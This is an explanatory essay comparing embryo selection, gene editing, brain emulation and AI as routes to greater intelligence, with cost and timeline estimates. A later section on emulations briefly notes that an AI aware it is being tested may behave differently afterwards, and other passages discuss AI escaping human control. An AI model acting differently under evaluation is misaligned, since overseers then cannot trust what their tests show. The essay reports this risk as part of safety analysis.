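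The 11.5-point figure comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten. The two papers disagree much less than they appear to, because Shulman and Bostrom's figure is a ceiling, while the score Karavani and colleagues used explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ. That corresponds to an accuracy of √0.043 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.3, so both estimates fit the same formula.

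Karavani and colleagues' stronger argument is that no one family can count on the average gain. They calculated that if the score explains 15% of the variation in IQ and parents of average IQ choose from ten embryos, the child's IQ would probably fall between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. About one such child in four would still be below the population average. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families. In five, according to the Science News article *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, that child was shorter than the family's average.

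### What Herasight and Nucleus can support

Herasight estimates a gain of six to nine IQ points, with six for five embryos. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of adult siblings in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Between siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with 0.355 standard deviations on a reasoning test. Siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people, so choosing the best of five gives

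1.16 × 0.71 × 0.355 × 15 ≈ 4.4 points

The researchers get from there to six by correcting for noise in the test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People who retake it often get a different result, which hides part of the genetic score's real effect. The correction raises 0.355 to 0.456 and the gain to about 5.6 points. The method is standard, but roughly a fifth of the claimed benefit depends on it. Herasight also does not disclose how it builds its score, so outsiders cannot check the accuracy.

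Nucleus advertises a larger figure. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company expects a gap of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points. With five embryos, the gain is 5.4 points, very close to Herasight's figure.

Both companies' claims are therefore plausible as averages. Karavani and colleagues calculated that a score that explained four times as much variation as theirs would double the gain from selecting among ten embryos, to about six points, and Herasight's score explains nearly that much. But the evidence comes from adults, and no company has followed selected children long enough to test their intelligence.

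In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found no proof that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening, because of a lack of evidence that it is safe and effective.

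There may not be much more to gain from selecting among ten embryos. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selection using polygenic scores based on common variants could add at most about nine IQ points. Including rare variants could raise that limit, but larger gains would mostly have to come from more embryos or repeated rounds of selection.

### Siblings, ancestry and side effects

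Some of a polygenic score's accuracy comes from differences in ancestry, or from genes that shaped how the parents behaved and so the home they provided. Carmi Lab points out in *Questions and answers on our paper* that embryos from one couple share all of that, so only the remaining accuracy helps to choose between them. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, Yujing Lin, Francesca Procopio and colleagues found that about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. Herasight's score lost only about an eighth of its strength among siblings, probably in part because the company left out data on years of schooling, which predict less well within families.

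Ancestry is a harder problem, because most of the available genomes come from people of European descent. Herasight's score had about 66% as much predictive strength in African Americans as in European American children, and 59% as much in East Asian Americans, though the second figure is based on only 136 children. At 66%, a gain of six points shrinks to four. The companies say they are working on the problem but need larger databases from other populations.

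Selecting for one trait can also change others. Carmi Lab notes that the genetic tendency towards a higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The Astral Codex Ten essay, whose author declares a conflict of interest concerning Herasight, replies that parents whose child got into Harvard would not worry that she was now slightly more likely to have anorexia. It argues that selection only picks from the variation that families already produce, so its side effects should be no stranger than those of being naturally clever. This argument works for a gain of six points, but it may not hold for genomes far outside the natural range.

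Few parents will get the full gain. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, covers why most of them do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If a couple gives equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, the expected gain in each falls by about 30%.

### Repeated selection with laboratory-grown eggs and sperm

Stem cells might supply the extra embryos. If a laboratory could turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells, and then into eggs, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. At an accuracy of 0.6, choosing the best of 100 embryos would gain about 11 IQ points. Anomaly calls this way of making eggs a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

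Iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009, would go further. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines the procedure. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and repeat the process. They could complete a generation of selection in each round without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults.

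Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, at an accuracy of 0.6, would add up to about 35 IQ points if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would probably do worse, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on, and repeated mixing of the DNA separates the variants in the score from the ones that affect the brain. The laboratory would also need embryos from many couples to avoid inbreeding.

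Researchers have grown mouse eggs from stem cells and raised healthy pups from them. No one has yet done this in humans, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect the first human birth from eggs or sperm grown this way in the 2030s. Repeated rounds of embryo selection would carry additional risks, because cells pick up mutations as they grow in a dish and any error could pass into the next round.

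### Editing embryos

Editing would let parents add variants that neither of them has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by copying a natural variant of a single gene, but his edits did not reproduce it. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos.

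Raising intelligence would take far more edits, because each variant has such a small effect. An editor also has to know exactly which variant causes the effect, whereas a polygenic score can use a nearby variant that embryos usually inherit along with it. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

Animal breeders avoid part of the problem by editing cells in a dish, keeping the ones that came out right, and cloning an animal from them. The company eGenesis has used this method to produce pigs with 69 edits as possible organ donors. Most of those edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so a few molecular guides could target all the copies, but raising intelligence would require different changes at hundreds of places in the genome.

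In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen favours creating a cell with a high-scoring genome, by editing or by selecting chromosomes, and growing a child from it. His goal is many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion reaches by chance. He calculates that if a score correlates with IQ at one third, raising it by ten standard deviations adds

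10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 points

If half of the score's predictive power came from differences between families, as in Lin and colleagues' data, the result would be about 35 points. Both figures assume that effects measured in ordinary people would still add up in someone whose score is ten standard deviations above average. Nobody alive has such a score, so no data can yet confirm this assumption.

Benson-Tilsen instead sees the main bottleneck as correcting the chemical marks on the DNA of cells grown in a dish. Eggs and sperm carry marks that control which genes an embryo uses, but dish-grown cells have the wrong ones, and researchers do not fully know what the right ones are or how to restore them. Benson-Tilsen also addresses what he calls Algernon's law, the argument that if evolution could have made us smarter without drawbacks, it would already have done so. A commenter on his survey replied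 that evolution takes time and may not have finished.

### Editing adult brains

Unlike embryos, adults could consent to gene editing, and nobody would have to wait for them to grow up. But the editor would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons. In mice, researchers have used viruses to carry an editor into the brain, where it disabled a single disease gene and lengthened the animals' lives. Nobody has shown that gene editing makes a healthy adult animal or person more intelligent.

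Benson-Tilsen expects much less from this method than from editing before birth. Many of the relevant genes act during development and are no longer active, the brain's most flexible periods of learning have passed, and the editors damage DNA. His optimistic guess is that gains would be limited to two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He also suggests transplanting more than 100 million new neurons. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, but a commenter who had researched the field warned that badly connected neurons can do more harm than missing ones.

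### Inequality, eugenics and the law

Early in the twentieth century, governments used eugenics to justify forced sterilisation and, in Nazi Germany, mass murder. Advocates of embryo selection answer that parents now make the choice without state coercion. The philosopher Julian Savulescu even argues that parents have a duty to select the best child they can. Critics doubt that the choice will stay free. Fechtel (2026) writes in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that companies like Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

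Cost is the more immediate problem. The Astral Codex Ten essay acknowledges that rich families will benefit first but predicts that prices will fall, just as the price of sequencing a genome fell from about $100 million in 2000 to about $100. But IVF itself still costs about $15,000 in the United States, hardly less than 25 years ago, and it requires weeks of hormones and minor surgery. Free IVF of the kind Israel offers would remove the expense for patients, but they would still need the hormones and surgery.

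Selecting embryos for intelligence is legal in the United States, and Martschenko and Trejo (2026) argue in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that the technology is dangerously underregulated there. British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious inherited disease (Progress Educational Trust, *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*). Public opinion is mostly hostile, and surveys have found that 13% to 28% of people favour testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby in 1978 and approval rose sharply afterwards.

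### The 25-year delay

A small gain in average IQ has a proportionally larger effect at the top of the range. An extra six points roughly triples a child's chance of an IQ above 145, from about 14 in 10,000 to about 40. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, similarly imagined a test offering a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". The effect on a whole country is slight because only 2 to 3% of American babies come from IVF. If all their parents selected for IQ, the number of Americans born each year who would develop an IQ above 145 would rise by about 5%.

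Those children would also take a long time to contribute. A child born from an embryo selected today would start research at about 25, in the early 2050s. On Schons's optimistic forecast, a human brain emulation would have been running for several years by then. Iterated selection is further off. If the first baby from laboratory-grown eggs is born in 2035, and researchers then spend ten years establishing that repeated rounds of selection are safe, the first scientists produced this way would begin work around 2070.

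Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, though some who share his hopes would halt AI development to make sure. The commenter who warned about transplants had left the field to work on AI safety and did not expect enough time for even one generation. Editing adults would avoid most of the wait, but Benson-Tilsen estimates that an adult who suddenly became much smarter might still need about ten years to master a new field.

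## The routes compared with stand-alone AI

Selected embryos would take 25 years to become scientists, and whether that is too long to wait depends on how fast the other routes progress. The table lists the nine cases and when each might reach its own goal, which for most of them is well short of general intelligence.

| Case | Demonstrated | Main limit | Cost | Likely date | Human character or control kept |
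|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain and Human Brain Project | Realistic activity in a simulated block of rat cortex | Estimated wiring, no goals or body | €607 million for the Human Brain Project | Both ended, in 2024 and 2023, without a thinking brain | None, since the model averages many rats |
| Fruit fly | Correct predictions for short paths from senses to muscles | Unknown synapse strengths and chemistry | About $100 million more, on Schons's estimate | 2029 to 2034 for a well-tested emulation | None |
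| MICrONS | Wiring and activity from the same mouse cortex | No new learning method for AI | $100 million | Main results in 2025; a whole mouse map will take many years | None |
| Human brain emulation | 86 billion simplified neurons with mostly guessed wiring | Mapping, tracing and the rules of plasticity | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s if all goes well, perhaps the 2090s | Potentially the most of any artificial system |
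| Stanford Digital Brain Project and similar models | Good predictions of a typical viewer's brain response | Thousands of neurons behind each reading | Undisclosed | Recordings until about 2031 | Imitates people's responses, not their choices |
| Thousand Brains Project | Recognition of 77 household objects from a few views | No language or complex tasks yet | Over $1 billion for Astera's related programme | No firm date | None, unless designers add it |
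| People with computers and AI | Faster programming, and one engineer directing 64 agents | People add less as the AI improves | $165,000 of computing for the Bun rewrite | In use now | High while people can still judge the work |
| Brain implants | 56 words a minute for a man who had lost clear speech | Slow human decisions, and surgery | Unknown for healthy users | Medical use now; no date for enhancement | The user stays human, but the AI may not share the user's goals |
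| Embryo selection and editing | Predicted gains of about six IQ points | Small effects and a long childhood | About $15,000 for IVF, plus the test | Early 2050s for the first adult researchers | Fully human |

The costs are not directly comparable, because some cover a whole programme and others a single user or project. The last column shows a trade-off between human character and independent intelligence. Amplification keeps the most human character because it starts with people, but for the same reason it produces no independent intelligence. Emulation might provide both, but it has the highest cost and one of the latest dates.

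### Stand-alone AI in December 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The model still fails more than half the projects, so it does not yet perform well across most of the work that people can do, but its score is about 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier.

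Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) listed the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and found that 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

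In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every contributor expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, and such estimates are unreliable. Even if general AI arrived 15 years later than forecast, though, it would still come before the earliest date that Schons gives for a human emulation.

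Money explains part of the difference. Nvidia's revenue for its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, and data centres supplied about 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That comes to

$115.8 billion × 0.93 ÷ 2,184 hours ≈ $49 million an hour

By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Including the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software, the total is probably no more than 5,000. A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the arrival of general AI includes a guess that the field receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year, less than Nvidia's data-centre sales in an hour. Three months of those sales would cover Schons's optimistic budget for a human emulation.

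Emulation might therefore seem much closer if it had AI's budget. The memo's author accepts this but doubts that anyone will spend that much on it before general AI arrives. Extra money would quickly buy microscopes, but training neuroscientists and learning which details of a neuron matter would take longer.

### Birds, aircraft and the proof that intelligence is possible

The human brain proves that general intelligence can exist in 1.2 litres of matter running on 20 watts. Supporters of emulation argue that evolution has already found a design that works, so engineers can copy it instead of discovering one. No other approach to AI began with a design already known to produce general intelligence.

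But the guarantee covers only a complete and accurate copy. Copying may take a lot of resources, and a partial copy might not be intelligent at all. Birds likewise proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and early designers studied them. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, measured the wings of storks. The Wright brothers noticed that soaring birds twist their wing tips to keep their balance, and built a biplane whose wings could twist. But they took their wing shapes from wind-tunnel tests of small models and got their thrust from a propeller, which no bird has, instead of copying feathers or flapping. The first human-powered aircraft to stay up by flapping its wings flew for about 20 seconds in 2010.

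The comparison favours borrowing a principle from the brain and ignoring the rest, roughly as AI developers did with neurons. Some of the brain's features exist because it had to be made of living cells, fit through a birth canal and run a body, and an engineer has no reason to keep them.

However, aircraft still cannot do everything birds can. A pigeon can land on a branch and find its own food on the ground. Similarly, copying more of the brain could be worthwhile if its low power use or its ability to learn from little data turns out to depend on details that engineers have ignored. Copying is also the only option for someone who wants to reproduce a particular person's memories.

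In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, compared enhancing human intelligence to enlarging a living bird in stages until it was as big and fast as a Boeing 747, without killing it or making it miserable. He compared building AI to building the 747, which he argued would be easier. Engineers enlarging the bird would still have to learn aerodynamics, since they could not safely alter it without knowing what kept it in the air. He concluded that AI would probably come before greatly enhanced or uploaded people.

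Yudkowsky's conclusion about the order looks right so far. His premise about understanding looks weaker, because developers have trained very capable AI systems without a theory of how those systems think. Embryo selection is a small exception among the ways to enhance humans. It can raise intelligence slightly without anyone knowing what the chosen variants do, because it stays within the range of brains that nature already produces. The bird argument applies fully only to the large changes he had in mind.

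### How soon an emulation could follow general AI

The 2026 memo asks what would happen if general AI arrived tomorrow and its owners wanted a human emulation as fast as possible. AI could take over the tracing, the proofreading and much of the experimental design. The remaining work is physical, and most of it has to happen in order:

1. **Finding the rules of learning, 3 to 12 months.** Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they change. The work needs at least two batches, one to derive the rules and another to check them.
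2. **Testing on a mouse, 2 to 4 months.** Researchers would scan a mouse's brain, run the model and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Each mistake would cost weeks or months.
3. **Scanning a person, 2 to 4 months.** Fixing and expanding the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available.

These figures add up to between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, about six months would be barely possible if simulations replaced most of the laboratory work, nothing failed and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys, because scanning destroys the brain and the team could not go back for a measurement it forgot.

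The weak point in the memo's argument is its assumption that an AI cleverer than any scientist would still need roughly today's methods. The memo argues that an individual's wiring amounts to petabytes of information, spread through the whole brain in features about 15 nanometres wide, and that no known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. That makes a harmless scan unlikely, but it does not rule out a faster way of cutting and imaging dead tissue. The memo's cost estimates are also rough, and Claude drafted most of the appendices behind them.

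One reader who commented on the memo agreed that emulation was unlikely to help. The comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay from late 2026, include stronger objections to pessimism about emulation. One commenter expects useful partial copies to come sooner, from AI models trained on brain data, without a full map of the brain. Each copy would behave like its original for only a limited time, but an organisation could run many of them, each doing a short piece of work and passing the rest on.

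How useful the copies would be depends on how long they last. The commenter gave more than a 20% chance that copies lasting six months could do enough within five years to save the world from dangerous AI. The essay's author found that figure reasonable but doubted that copies lasting two minutes, or even 30, would work. The author thought five or ten hours could plausibly be enough, and a month probably would be. A person needs time to understand a problem before contributing to it, so a copy that cannot form memories would never reach the point of contributing. Current models trained on brain recordings can predict a viewer's response to a film but are far from able to do a day's work.

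An emulation would also be slow and expensive beside the AI that helped to build it. At $2 an hour for each chip, the memo's central case of 20,000 chips costs

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

The chips could run the emulation at up to about five times normal speed. The emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and all the chips must finish each step before starting the next. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step, which fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times normal speed but not the 10 available at ten times. At up to five times normal speed, an hour of the emulated person's thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

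It may be possible to approximate the emulation with less computation, for example by training a smaller network to imitate it, but the result would be only a simulation of the person.

### If enhanced people came first

People who fear that AI will escape human control care less about the speed of the other routes than about getting a greater intelligence whose values they already know. In 2008 Yudkowsky described all human minds as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and warned that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. On that view, a cleverer person would very probably care about what people care about, but nobody can assume that a clever machine will.

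Yudkowsky later turned this into a strategy. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, explains that Yudkowsky sees human enhancement as a way out of the danger, perhaps the main one, once people have secured a delay, which may not last. Smarter people would use the time to work out how to build AI safely. This fits his earlier comparison, because if AI comes first by default, enhancement can help only if somebody stops AI.

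The halt would have to last for decades if the enhancement were genetic. Even people who share the fear disagree widely about whether that is feasible, as in the discussion beneath the essay on emulation. The author thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay general AI considerably. A commenter replies that an indefinite delay would mean shutting down relevant basic research everywhere, when even research into cheap ways of enriching uranium is still legal.

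The commenter also doubts that cleverer people would change the balance, because they would be equally better at making AI safe and at making it powerful. Enhancement helps only if the new talent goes mainly into safety, or if cleverer people are more likely to see the danger and hold back. Benson-Tilsen believes that enhancement probably reduces the risk overall. Nobody has yet produced such people, so there is no evidence either way.

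### If emulations came first

An emulation starts with human values, and its owners could copy it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by the computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to use these properties by uploading AI safety researchers. Most proposals for safe AI try to slow AI down or make safety research more productive. Uploading would offer a third way, because the uploaded researchers could run faster. An upload might also offer a better guarantee of good intentions than a language model doing the same research.

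The memo's figures weaken the case for the plan. Uploads running at five times normal speed would be useful but not transformative, and they would probably arrive after the AI they were supposed to make safe. The philosopher Bradford Saad once thought emulations might help with alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. He has become pessimistic, partly because he thinks emulations are very unlikely to arrive before the critical period.

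Trusting an emulation also requires trusting every measurement behind it. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood, memory and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules of plasticity might behave like someone who is drunk or mentally ill. Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has faced, able to alter its own mind and perhaps to run as many copies of itself. People have rarely been safe from humans with unlimited power over them, so a faithful copy of a human could still be dangerous.

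Developers can inspect every connection in an engineered AI, test it millions of times and retrain it when it misbehaves. The memo's author thinks these advantages are enough reason to doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy. The argument is weaker because developers cannot yet reliably interpret what they inspect. An AI that knows it is being tested may also behave differently afterwards. Human motives are sometimes bad, but their range is at least known.

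Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a world that reached emulation first would probably still go on to build artificial minds, so it would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulations might make the second transition safer by providing more and faster researchers, but reaching emulation first would reduce the overall risk only if that benefit outweighed the risk of the first transition.

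The case for spending money on emulation now is strongest if governments might halt AI development at the brink of general intelligence and then need something to do with the time. The memo includes a simple model of this. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, an emulation takes T months to build, and earlier research would save Δ months. The research matters only if the halt would have collapsed in the months saved, and the probability of that is about

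h × Δ × e^(−hT)

A very stable halt makes the saving unnecessary, and a very unstable one collapses before any emulation is ready. The probability is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ ÷ (2.718 × T). The memo estimates that $100 million spent before general AI would save about 0.3 months out of 12, so

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Even in the best case, the money would change the outcome less than one time in a hundred. This result depends heavily on the estimate of 0.3 months, which is a guess. The estimate is low because the memo assumes general AI would quickly redo most of the earlier research. Someone who expects general AI to be weaker at experimental biology would put it much higher.

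### If emulation research stopped halfway

Bostrom also worried that emulation researchers who understood parts of the brain could use that knowledge to build AI long before they could copy a whole person. Nobody would fully understand this brain-like AI, and it would lack the human values that make emulation attractive. Bostrom thought it could be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed from clear principles.

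*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* turns this worry into a general objection. Its author would welcome a finished human emulation, but argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm. Researchers will understand different parts of the brain at different times, so for a long period some of the brain's methods will be available before a complete person can be emulated. AI companies are better placed than anyone else to use those methods. A secret project could in theory keep the methods from them, but the work is too large, and needs too many outside specialists, to stay secret until the end.

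*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns especially against using machine learning to fill in what researchers cannot measure. Training rewards any mechanism that performs the task, and such a mechanism is easier to find than the one a human brain uses. The essay imagines an almost complete emulation that acts like a person for 30 seconds, then behaves less and less like one as its artificial learning rules take over. The fly research shows how natural this shortcut is, since the best model of the fly's visual system got its missing values from training on a task.

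One commenter, relying on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning system and a steering system, accepts the argument for emulation as a whole but not for brain mapping. In the commenter's view, a connectome is a snapshot that might show what an animal knows but would add little about how the cortex learns, which tens of thousands of studies have already examined. The commenter also argues that copying the cortex without understanding it would be no shortcut, claiming that even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the 1972 game *Pong* in real time if it has to track every transistor.

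A map could help much more with understanding the steering system, where the commenter hopes to find the origins of compassion. Laboratories characterise about ten of that system's few thousand distinct groups of neurons a year, so characterising them all at that pace would take centuries.

The author is not persuaded, because a published map of a mouse's brain would make it easier to build a working copy of its cortex, which someone else could then enlarge and train. The main disagreement is over whether a map would reveal anything still unknown about the cortex. The MICrONS data have been public since 2021 and have not yet given AI a new way to learn, which lends some support to the defenders of mapping. However, a complete emulation project would collect far more than wiring data, and both sides agree that this would be the source of the danger.

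### What each route gives the others

So far, AI has helped both routes more than they have helped AI. Neural networks trace the neurons in every large connectome, which is a major reason mapping has become so much cheaper. They also turn signals from brain implants into sentences. Language models have changed what a person with a computer can do more than any other tool since Engelbart's demonstration. A general AI would improve all of this work, and might make proofreading a map of a human brain almost free.

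Amplification is the only route that clearly helps advance stand-alone AI in return. Programmers use AI to build its next version, so AI tools and stand-alone AI now improve together.

Brain research returns much less. The 2026 memo lists 20 important ideas in modern AI and finds that neuroscience directly caused two of them, the artificial neural network and the convolutional network. Another five have a looser connection. The remaining 13 owe it nothing significant. From this record and from research budgets, the memo estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of current progress in AI. An extra $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience, so it would speed up AI by

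0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.2%

or less than a day for each year that remains until general AI. If that is right, emulation research is neither a fast route to general AI nor much of a danger on the way.

The estimate assumes that the future will resemble the past, but brain research could contribute through one large discovery. The memo allows for this with a 20% chance per decade of a finding that brings general AI five years closer, which would raise the expected contribution to about 10%. The essay on emulation similarly argues that AI has taken little from the brain because neuroscientists don't yet understand enough of it to be useful. It names two well-funded groups that are trying to change that: Astera's group and Flourish, a company with $500 million that is looking for the brain's core algorithm. They may succeed, but they are competing with AI systems that are improving without insights from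 the brain.
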